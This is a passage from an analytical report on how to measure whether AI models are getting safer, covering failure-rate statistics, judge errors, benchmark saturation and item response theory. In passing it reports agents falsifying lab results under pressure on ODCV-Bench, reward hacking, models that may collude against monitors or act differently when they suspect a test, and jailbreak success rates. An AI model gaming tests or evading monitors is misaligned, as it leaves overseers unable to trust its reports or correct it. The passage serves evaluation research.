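Safety scores also depend on how a failure is defined. Mitra originally counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a failure, which gave Gemma 4 a failure rate of 33.9%. The revised count gave 12.3%. The revision changed the failure rates but not the ranking of the models, whereas in Franco's study a different threshold for agreement between judges did change the ranking.

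The strength of the attack also affects how large a safety gain appears. Without any search for better attacks, the success rates for the four Gemma generations were 5.2%, 5.2%, 11.3% and 4.6%. Gemma 4 looks barely safer than Gemma 1 on that weaker test, but its failure rate is more than 40% lower on the stronger one. *SoK*, a 2026 review of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues, adds that an attack with a high success rate may not work consistently when repeated. The UK AI Security Institute also records how long it takes to find a working attack, which a success rate does not measure.

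### Has improvement slowed?

There is reasonably good evidence that, over about two years, newer proprietary and open-weight models complied with fewer plain harmful requests. But a buyer can't assume that the next version will be safer than the last when it works as an agent under pressure or comes under attack.

There is much less evidence on whether improvement has slowed. Gemma comes closest to meeting the conditions, with four generations tested under one procedure, but the jump at Gemma 3 is larger than any steady trend around it. The same problem would arise with Claude even if the attacker had stayed the same, because results that go down, up and down again have no single rate of improvement that could slow.

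The calculation is possible for one series already described, Anthropic's sandbox test of Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. It gives a bend of about 0.27, which means improvement sped up, and the test is large enough to rule out chance. But this is one developer's own test of one behaviour, and the calculation assumes that the judge and settings stayed the same. The result is a counterexample to the claim that gains always shrink, but it isn't evidence about safety work as a whole.

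Better evidence would not be expensive. Li and colleagues put the cost of running all 21 models through ODCV-Bench at $1,500 to $2,500. Adding a third generation to each of the nine product lines would probably cost about $1,000 or less, provided the developers still offered the older models. The test's small size is a bigger obstacle than its cost. If all three models in a line failed about 30% of the time, 80 runs each would reveal a slowdown only if the bend exceeded roughly 2.3, meaning that the second step left more than twice as large a fraction of the failures as the first.

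### Improvement that falls short of the stakes

Safety can also fall behind what is needed even if it keeps improving at the same rate. In March 2026, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argued in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that models become better aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. He says developers have not fully solved problems such as vulnerability to attacks, dishonesty and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task).

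If the failure rate halves every year while the harm from an average failure triples, expected harm per use rises by 50% each year, even though the failure rate falls in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Barak therefore wants the failure rate to fall faster, whether or not its decline has begun to slow.

He calls the graphs fake because they show his intuitions rather than data. The robot test fits his view that alignment improves as models advance, but the ODCV-Bench results for Grok and GPT don't, at least for agents under pressure.

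Barak also thinks the field has avoided one plateau. Developers used to train models largely on people's ratings of their answers, and that method might have stopped producing gains once models became too capable for people to supervise reliably. In his view, alignment has kept improving past that point, partly because developers can use models to monitor other models. This works only while the models don't collude or pursue hidden aims. If they started to, Barak expects developers would have trouble measuring alignment at all, because models already have a good deal of situational awareness.

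## Detecting a difference between two low failure rates

On ODCV-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 failed one of its 80 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 failed none. The newer model may be safer, or the difference may be due to chance. Any test that models rarely fail will produce results like this, and comparing two low failure rates takes many more cases than comparing two high ones.

### How many cases a comparison needs

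A failure rate measured on a sample of prompts differs from the true rate by chance. If the true rate is p and the sample has n independent prompts, the typical size of this difference (the standard error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that fails 1% of the time, a test of 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so chance alone could plausibly produce a measured rate anywhere between 0.4% and 1.6%.

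A comparison of two models contains the errors of both. Before running one, testers usually choose a significance level and a power. A 5% significance level means that two equally safe models would appear to differ only 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that a real difference of a given size would be detected 80% of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number of questions this takes. When each model answers a separate set of prompts once, and each answer either passes or fails, the formula becomes

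n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of cases per model, and p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates of the old and new models. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

Suppose the new model fails half as often as the old one. Detecting the change takes about 430 prompts per model if the old rate was 10%, 4,670 if it was 1%, and 47,000 if it was 0.1%. At low rates, the tester needs about 47 failures from the old model and 23 from the new one, and rarer failures take more prompts to collect.

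*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) lists the sizes of several common safety benchmarks. From these sizes, the formula gives the lowest starting failure rate at which each benchmark could reliably detect a halving.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Lowest starting failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 34% |
| HarmBench (a widely used subset) | 400 | 11% |
| AirBench | 5,694 | 0.8% |
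| SALAD-Bench | 21,318 | 0.2% |

Below these rates, a real gain can easily look like no gain. In the earlier example, where the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.5% on a 400-prompt benchmark, the safer model would fail at least as often as the other more than a quarter of the time, and the difference would be statistically significant only slightly more than a tenth of the time.

Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example that aims to detect a difference of three percentage points. A difference of that size suits tests of ability, but a model that fails 1% of the time can't improve by three points. According to the formula, a test with 1,000 prompts per model can reliably detect a halving of the failure rate only if the rate starts at about 4.5% or higher.

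Larger tests are affordable for single prompts, but less so for agents. Li and colleagues reported a cost of roughly $0.90 to $1.50 a run for ODCV-Bench, so the 94,000 runs needed to detect a fall in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05% would cost around $85,000 to $141,000. The test would also need tens of thousands of different scenarios, and ODCV-Bench has 40.

### What a clean run rules out

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes all of n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time is the solution to

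(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If there are no failures in 500 cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 0.6%, which would still allow up to 6,000 failures in a million similar requests.

Two models can both pass every case even if one is much safer. On a 500-case test, a model with a true failure rate of 0.2% would have a 37% chance of passing every case, and a model with a rate of 0.02% would have a 90% chance.

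The usual error bar hides this uncertainty because it is calculated from the measured failure rate, so when that rate is zero, the standard error is zero too. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data. With 100 questions and true scores spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The problem is much worse near zero. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 37% chance of passing all of 100 prompts, and the interval then contains only 0%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. For 500 prompts with no failures, these extend to about 0.75%, slightly above the rule of three because they allow for error at both ends.

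Opus 4.7 had no failures in 80 runs, which gives an upper bound of 3.7% on its failure rate, well above the 1.3% that Opus 4.5 scored. This bound assumes that the runs are independent, but ODCV-Bench has two versions of each scenario. A model that falsifies laboratory results in one version will probably be more likely to do so in the other. If the two versions always gave the same result, there would be only 40 independent cases and the bound would be 7.2%.

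### Repeated runs and related prompts

Survey statisticians measure the cost of such overlap with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between scenarios. ρ is 0 if the choice of scenario makes no difference and 1 if every run of a scenario gives the same result. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases. If a tester runs ten scenarios 50 times each and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 25.5, so the 500 runs are equivalent to about 20 independent cases.

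To correct for this, Miller recommends clustered standard errors:

SE² = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The naive standard error treats all n results as independent. The clustered standard error also accounts for each pair of results from the same cluster, such as two runs of one scenario, by multiplying their differences from the average score. If results in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the average, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the naive one, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

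Clustered standard errors work poorly when there are few clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) drew sets of 100 maths problems from either 100 templates or ten. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 with ten. With ten templates, 95% intervals that ignored the shared templates contained the correct score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, a method similar to clustered standard errors, raised this to 85%. Estimating ρ from other data and using it to widen the intervals worked better, raising coverage to between 93% and 98% across the sets that reused templates.

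The value of ρ was 0.74 for the maths templates but only about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software repository. Both are tests of ability, so testers would have to estimate ρ separately for safety scenarios.

Clustered standard errors don't help when a model passes every run, because every result equals the average and the formula gives zero. Suppose a model passes all 500 runs of the ten scenarios. If each scenario always gives the same result, the runs amount to only ten independent cases, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 26% rather than 0.6%.

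Later work has made these methods easier to apply. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for clustered and paired comparisons, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. But many researchers still don't report even basic error bars. In their survey *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

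### Comparing models on the same prompts

Testers can recover some precision by giving both models the same prompts and comparing their answers prompt by prompt. Some prompts are harder than others, and a paired comparison removes much of the variation this causes. Miller shows that pairing reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance between the two models' scores, divided by the number of questions. Pairing therefore helps more when the same prompts are hard for both models.

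To detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the unpaired comparison needs 4,670 prompts. If the new model fails only on prompts the old model also failed, a paired comparison needs about 1,560. If half of the new model's failures are on prompts the old model passed, it needs about 3,130. If the two models' failures are unrelated, pairing does not reduce the number of prompts needed.

A paired comparison depends on the prompts where the two models' results differ. If the old model fails six prompts that the new one passes, and the reverse never happens, the difference is significant at the 5% level, because six differences would all go in the same direction by chance only about 3% of the time.

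Running each prompt several times may also help. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in paired comparisons, randomness in the models' answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging repeated answers can greatly increase statistical power. In safety tests, repeats are useful if any prompt can occasionally produce a bad answer, but if all failures come from a few prompts that always produce one, only new prompts add information.

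Pairing also requires results for each prompt, so a reader with only two published totals can't do it. When an attacker searches for new prompts against each model, as in Mitra's tests of Gemma, the prompts differ between models, so the tester can pair only the underlying harmful requests.

### How judge errors set a floor

The calculations so far assume that every failure is correctly labelled. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, relate the failure rate a judge reports to the true one:

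judged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures (its true positive rate, or TPR) and labels 1% of safe answers unsafe (its false positive rate, or FPR). A model with a true failure rate of 1% would have a judged failure rate of 1.89%. If safety work cuts the true rate tenfold, to 0.1%, the judged rate falls only to 1.09%. About eleven of every twelve flagged answers are then false alarms, and even a model that never failed would have a judged rate of 1%.

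The false alarms also add noise, so it takes more cases to detect a halving.

| True failure rate | Judged failure rate | Cases per model with a perfect judge | Cases per model with this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 9.9% to 5.45% | 430 | 560 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 1.89% to 1.45% | 4,670 | 13,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 1.09% to 1.04% | 47,000 | 840,000 |

The results in the table depend on the judge having the same error rates for both models. If it mislabelled 1.8% of the new model's safe answers instead of 1%, both models would have a judged failure rate of 1.89%, which would hide the tenfold fall in the true rate. A larger sample would not correct this error.

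If both error rates are known, reversing the formula gives the true rate. Feng and colleagues estimate the error rates from a small set of human-labelled responses and allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a few human labels with many from a judge. But when failures are rare, a small set doesn't give precise enough estimates. Suppose people check 500 safe answers and find that the judge mislabelled five. The 95% interval for its false positive rate runs from 0.4% to 2.3%. With a judged rate of 1.09%, the true failure rate could then be anything from zero to about 0.7%.

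It may be more efficient for people to check only the answers that the judge flags. In a test of 47,000 cases with a true failure rate of 0.1%, they would check about 510 answers. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures that the judge missed.

### How often judges are wrong

Recent studies suggest that a 1% false positive rate is optimistic. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept audio, compared a judge's labels with human labels on 500 responses. The judge missed three of 186 unsafe answers but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, or 14%. In all 43, the model had refused and then added related but harmless material, such as an explanation of the danger. Models trained to give "safe completions" may produce more answers of this kind, so a judge like this one could understate their improvement.

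Other judges miss more failures. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a judge checking 270 responses missed 26 unsafe ones and wrongly flagged ten safe ones. The study reports error rates of 9.6% and 3.7%, which are shares of all 270 responses. Based on its other figures, the judge missed about 13% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones.

Many studies report only how often the judge and people agree. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports 93.8% agreement on whether an answer was unsafe, and in *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) a majority vote of five judges matched the human consensus 92.2% of the time. However, if a model fails 1% of the time, a judge that labels every answer safe will be right 99% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. In *MHSafeEval*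 (2026), a test of mental health conversations, agreement was 78% to 87% but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

An LLM judge's accuracy also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges recognise explicit harm such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

Safety judges do worst on jailbreak tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges against human labels for 6,642 responses from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. However, the sample included only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy cases. Accuracy across all responses would probably be much higher.

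The more relevant finding for attack success rates is that, by the study's counts, people rated 5,205 of the flagged responses harmless and 1,437 harmful, although the percentages printed beside the counts are reversed. False alarms matter most when an attacker tries many times and one flagged response counts as success. With a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors, 100 harmless responses have a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm. In one of the study's comparisons, an attack of this type had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

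Using several judges helps with only part of the problem. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed 141 responses to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark, each rated by three judges. Differences between the judges, including disagreements over particular responses and prompt wordings, accounted for 73% of the variance in the estimated score. In the paper's safety and political applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, and more test items would not reduce the error from the choice of judge. Using three judges and three prompt wordings roughly halved the standard error, at nine times the cost.

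But averaging removes only the errors that judges don't share. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Messing also distinguishes consistency from correctness, which has to be checked against outside evidence such as human labels. Those labels are imperfect too. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, agreement between the two experts who checked the judge had a kappa of only 0.69.

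### Prompts that do not represent use

Miller's formulas treat test questions as a random draw from a larger population of questions. Safety benchmark questions are rarely a random sample of what people ask, and a larger sample from the wrong population only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. In Qiu's coding tests, for example, the average score shifted by three to four points when every software repository had the same chance of selection, regardless of how many tasks it contained.

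Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of single requests and 2% of long conversations. If half of its real use consists of long conversations, its overall failure rate is 1.05%. If long conversations make up only 5% of a benchmark's cases, the model's failure rate there is 0.195%, less than a fifth as high. Adding more cases in the same proportions would not close this gap.

If safety work halves the failure rate in long conversations, the failure rate in real use drops from 1.05% to 0.55%. A test with the same mix of conversations as real use could detect that drop with about 5,000 cases per model. On the benchmark, the rate falls from 0.195% to 0.145%, which would take about 107,000 cases per model to detect. Drawing cases from real use would correct the mix, but seriously harmful requests may be so rare there that testers would need even larger samples, or estimators that avoid brute-force sampling.

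## How fixed safety benchmarks stop separating models

A larger sample makes a small difference easier to detect, but a benchmark has a fixed number of prompts. As models improve, more of those prompts get a safe answer from every model and so no longer help to rank the models.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and the best score is close to the highest the benchmark allows. If the top models cluster well below that limit, they call the benchmark stagnated. In slides for a conference talk with the same title, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example of stagnation that ended with a breakthrough in how models work. On a test of harmful requests, models clustered at 60% have plenty of room to score higher but haven't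 done so, while models clustered at 99% may be improving without any visible effect on the score.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues express saturation as a number between 0 and 1. They start from the number of items, n, and the scores of the best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅. Then they calculate

n_eff = √n

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

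SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, and R is the difference measured in standard errors. If the scores are equal, R is 0 and the index is 1. An index from 0.7 to 0.9 counts as high, and one above 0.9 counts as very high.

Suppose the best model on a 400-item benchmark scores 99% and the fifth-best scores 97%, so the fifth-best fails three times as often. The effective sample size is 20, which gives a standard error of 4.4 percentage points and a high index of 0.81. If the formula uses all 400 items instead, the standard error falls to 1 point and the index to 0.02, which is low. The difference between the two models is then barely significant at the 5% level.

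Akhtar and colleagues use the square root to keep the index from depending too strongly on the size of the benchmark. For 400 items, this is equivalent to assuming a design effect of 20, which is reasonable if many prompts are near-copies but far too pessimistic if they are independent. A benchmark with more than about 120 items can therefore be rated highly saturated even when the gap between models passes the ordinary significance test.

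The index also doesn't measure how close the scores are to the limit. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the top five models scored between 82.9% and 87.7%. With the 564 questions the paper lists, the index is 0.80, even though the best model got about one question in eight wrong. A high index can therefore mean stagnation as well as saturation. If all five models score 100%, the standard error is zero and the index is undefined.

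Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 benchmarks for text models, chosen mainly from the technical reports of large developers. The index was high or very high for 29 of them. Benchmarks with private test questions were not visibly less saturated, but there were only eight of them, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks (55% of those over five years old and 43% of those under two), but the trend was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks had lower indices, partly because of the formula. For example, scores of 99% and 97% would give an index of 0.36 on 10,000 items instead of 0.81.

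Only one of the 60 benchmarks, AIR-Bench, is clearly a safety benchmark. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, is arguably another. The finding that about half of the 60 are saturated is therefore almost entirely about tests of ability.

### Which safety benchmarks are saturated?

More direct evidence comes from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages the results of five safety datasets. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the four that contain harmful requests. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, even though a response passed only if two judge models both gave it full marks. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67% and was the only one on which the models' results varied enough for further analysis.

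An average over weak and strong models doesn't show how many score near the maximum. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on Anthropic Red Team, one of the three saturated datasets. None of the 82 models tested on AIR-Bench scored that high.

Including saturated datasets in an average makes it less sensitive. If the five HELM datasets count equally, a ten-point gain on HarmBench, the only one that still separates models, raises the overall score by just two points. Even that gain would be hard to interpret, because HarmBench mixes different behaviours. A quarter of its items ask for copyrighted text, and whether a model can reproduce it depends mostly on what the model memorised in training. Stewart and colleagues predicted models' answers better with separate scores for direct requests,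 requests embedded in a longer context and copyright requests than with a single score. A model could therefore improve on HarmBench by reproducing fewer song lyrics, without getting any better at refusing dangerous requests.

Saturation also varies by type of risk. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 94 kinds of risk. Nearly all did well on long-established concerns such as hate speech and illegal activity, but did much worse on risks from autonomous agents and from the use of AI in science. Tong and colleagues suggest this is because developers have had more time to train their models on the older risks. If so, high scores on the older tests are encouraging for those risks but are little evidence that models handle the newer ones well.

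### Why easy items carry little information

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, shows how much a benchmark loses as its items become easy. It treats the model as a person sitting an exam. Each model has an *ability*, θ, which in a safety test is its tendency to give the safe answer. Each item has a *difficulty*, b, and a *discrimination*, a. The probability that the model passes the item is

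P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of passing. Discrimination determines how steeply that chance rises as ability increases. An item with high discrimination separates models just above its difficulty from those just below it.

The information that an item provides about a model's ability is

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

P(1 − P) is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.0099 at 99%, about 25 times lower. Testers learn little from an answer they could have predicted. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. The table shows the results for a benchmark of 400 items with the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1.

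| Pass rate | Information per item | Standard error of ability | Rise in ability if failures halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 1.6 | 0.69 |

Once failures are rare, halving them raises ability by about 0.7, but the standard error of the difference grows as the pass rate rises. Between a model with a 99% pass rate and one that fails half as often, that standard error is about 0.87, which is larger than the gain. The figure for 99.9% is only a rough guide, since a model with that pass rate would pass all 400 items about two-thirds of the time.

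Spagliardi and colleagues argue that ability estimates from item response theory can still separate models whose scores are all near 100%. On Anthropic Red Team, models scoring 95.7% and 99.9% can differ by nearly five units of ability. But the benchmark has 1,000 items, so these scores mean 43 failures and one failure, a difference that is obvious without ability estimates. Most of the extra distance comes from the change of scale, because the log-odds of the two pass rates already differ by 3.8. The top model's exact position is also very uncertain, since one failure in 1,000 is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.56%.

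### Shorter tests

In August 2026, two independent researchers and two from the UK AI Security Institute published *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah et al., 2026), which they call the largest analysis of this kind. They collected answers from up to 192 models to more than 5,000 items across eight benchmarks covering harmful requests, over-refusal and truthfulness.

Three factors, labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variation in ability between models. The evidence is strong that the results need at least two factors rather than a single scale of safety, but the case for a third is weaker. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. An average of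 such tests can therefore stay flat while a model becomes much more cautious, because higher scores on the first two can offset a lower score on the third.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used the item estimates to shorten the benchmarks through adaptive testing. A program chooses each item to be the most informative at the model's estimated ability, then updates that estimate after the answer. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten items chosen this way predicted the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. They also ranked the models nearly as the full benchmarks did, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. With 50 items, however, random selection predicted the score at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

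Spagliardi and colleagues found that six adaptively chosen items out of the 5,694 in AIR-Bench were enough for a correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking. But on SafetyBench, random selection reached a correlation of 0.9 with fewer items than any other method.

Even the best selection of items can't provide information that the full benchmark lacks. Suppose every frontier model passes 380 of a benchmark's 400 items, and only the other 20 separate them. An adaptive test could find those 20 and use 95% fewer items, but it would not rank the models any more precisely than the full benchmark. If the models pass all 400, no selection will separate them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore removed items on which all models had the same result before fitting their statistical model.

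Very discriminating items could partly make up for a high pass rate, because information increases with the square of discrimination. But such items are scarce, and identifying them reliably takes many models. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted an uncorrected model to half of their sample, the 25 most discriminating items on the AdvBench benchmark kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half. A statistical correction raised this to 68%.

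Reproducing a ranking of very different models is also easier than measuring one developer's latest gain. A fixed 25-item test of refusal strictness predicted the full score with a typical error of 4.7 percentage points. With that error, the test can distinguish a model that passes 60% of items from one that passes 90%, but not one that passes 98% from one that passes 99%. The sample did not include the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2026, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that the same items may not remain informative for future models.

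### Tests that still spread models widely

Some safety tests aren't saturated. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) describes an updated version of AIR-Bench, whose original prompts date from 2024. A program searches new laws and policies for risks that the benchmark doesn't cover, and language models write prompts for those risks, with optional human review. The update also includes rewritten versions of all the old prompts. It has 335 risk categories, up from 314.

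Naphade tested 14 models on 2,680 prompts in four languages. A judge model gave one point for a refusal, half a point for a partial or evasive answer and none for full compliance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores, while average scores for the other 12 ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. But the developers' filters had blocked every prompt before it reached the two top-scoring models. Their scores are evidence that the filters catch such requests, but they don't measure the safety of the models themselves. With the same filter in place, a successor to Opus 4.8 would get the same score whether it was much safer or much less safe.

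Claude Haiku 4.5 already had a perfect score in 23 of the 43 broader categories that Naphade reports, so its score can rise only in the other 20. Its lowest scores were 0.21 for automated decision-making and 0.42 for advice in heavily regulized industries, where several other models scored zero or close to it. Scores that low may mean that developers and the benchmark's creators disagree about whether such requests are harmful. A higher score would then reflect a change of policy more than a gain in safety.

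A test can therefore show a wide spread between developers and still fail to detect the leader's next gain. ODCV-Bench, the test of agents under pressure to meet a target, puts Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 more than 60 percentage points apart, but it can't detect any further improvement by Claude.

A fixed benchmark may not reliably detect improvement in the safest model, even when that model still has some failures left. In the hospital robot test, the safest model failed on 17 of the 270 instructions. If its successor failed half as often, an unpaired comparison of the two would probably not reach statistical significance. The weakest model failed on nearly all the instructions, so its developer could easily demonstrate a large gain on the same test.

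### Harder items and newer prompts

One way to make the test harder is to combine the existing requests with jailbreaks. When Tong and colleagues did this, failure rates on the older content risks rose severalfold or more for Llama models that had seemed safe. Claude models held up well and in some cases failed less often than without the attacks. The harder test therefore widened the gap between developers but added little room to measure improvement among the safest models. It also relies on judges to label responses to jailbreaks, which they do particularly badly.

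Another option is to discard the prompts that every model passes, as OpenAI did with StrongReject. But some of the remaining failures can be due to chance. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of failing each of 1,000 prompts, and a tester builds a new benchmark from the ten or so it happens to fail. The same model would probably pass all of them on a second run. A successor that is no safer would do just as well and appear to have fixed the problem. To avoid this, the tester has to rerun the old model on the new benchmark and compare the successor with that result.

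New prompts also help less than one might expect. Naphade ran all 14 models on both the 2024 prompts and the English part of the new version, with the same judge. These are some of the average scores:

| Model | 2024 prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
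| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Scores averaged 0.06 lower on the new prompts, and Kimi K2 fell from fourth place to ninth. But the update gave the top models no more room to improve. The two models behind filters kept their perfect scores, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored no lower on the new prompts than on the old ones.

### Linking old and new tests

Replacing a test makes progress harder to track, because a lower score could mean a less safe model or harder prompts. This is why MLCommons warned against comparing the two versions of its jailbreak benchmark. Testers can connect the old and new scales by running some old models on the new test.

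Suppose an old model passes 98% of the old test and 70% of the new one, while its successor passes 85% of the new one. The odds of passing the new test are 2.3 to 1 for the old model and 5.7 to 1 for the successor, which is 2.4 times as high. The old model's odds on the old test are 49 to 1. If the successor has the same advantage there, its odds would be 119 to 1, a failure rate of 0.8%. The clear gain on the new test would then correspond to a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 0.8% on the old one, which 400 prompts would usually be too few to detect.

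This calculation assumes that the two tests measure the same tendency and that their items separate models equally well. With Naphade's results, the converted score depends on which old model links the tests. Suppose the averages are treated as pass rates and a new model scores 0.80 on the new prompts. That converts to about 0.90 on the 2024 prompts if DeepSeek V3.2 is the link, but only about 0.78 if Claude Haiku 4.5 is. Using many old models would reduce the influence of any one of them, but the tests would still differ in what they measure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 can't be links, because their perfect scores on both tests don't show which is harder. The link must therefore come from models that are less safe than the ones testers most want to compare.

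The old models also have to stay the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried one model through its provider twice, two months apart, and its results differed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with about 2% expected from ordinary variation. The model's name had not changed, so a tester using it to link benchmarks could have mistaken a change in the model for a change in difficulty. Open-weight models avoid this problem because testers can keep their own copies, but they may not resemble the closed models whose progress is in question.

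### Reading the passes

Testers can sometimes learn more from a saturated test by looking at how models passed. In AIR-BENCH Live, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores because filters stopped every prompt sent to them. Likewise, part of Claude Fable 5's apparent advantage over Opus 4.8 under attack came from empty replies.

Agent tests provide more evidence, because the transcript of a successful run records everything the model did. On ODCV-Bench, an agent can pass because it noticed a way to falsify the results and decided against it, or because it never noticed, as may have happened with the small version of gpt-oss. Suppose the successor to Claude Opus 4.7 also passed all 80 runs, and its transcripts showed that it had found twice as many shortcuts as Opus 4.7 had and declined them all. That would be evidence of greater restraint, but the score wouldn't reflect it.

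One person can read 80 transcripts, but testers would need a model to read thousands, and its mistakes would add to the judge's. The tested model can also notice a shortcut without mentioning it, so its silence is weak evidence that it missed the shortcut. Even when the model mentions the shortcut and declines it, it may have declined only because it suspected a test.

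## Changes that hide or imitate a safety gain

A comparison between two models can mislead even on a large test that neither has saturated. From one release to the next, models usually become more capable and people use them for more work. Developers adjust how readily the models refuse, and testers replace their prompts, judges and attacks. Newer models may also be better at recognising when they are being tested. Any of these changes can raise or lower a safety score or an incident count without a matching change in safety.

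### More use and longer tasks

When people use a model more, total failures can rise even though the failure rate falls. An agent that fails on 2% of 1,000 tasks produces 20 failures, while a successor that fails on 1% of 4,000 tasks produces 40. The higher count means more harm, but it isn't evidence that the new agent behaves worse on any given task.

Longer tasks can hide a drop in the failure rate per step. Suppose each step of a task has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, independently of the other steps. A 20-step task then goes wrong 2.0% of the time. If the next model halves the chance per step but takes on 80-step tasks, 3.9% of its tasks go wrong, so the failure rate per task nearly doubles even though each step is safer. Developers can separate the effect of task length from the change in safety per step by running both models on the same tasks and by publishing the number of tasks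 and steps along with the number of failures.

### Models too weak to cause harm

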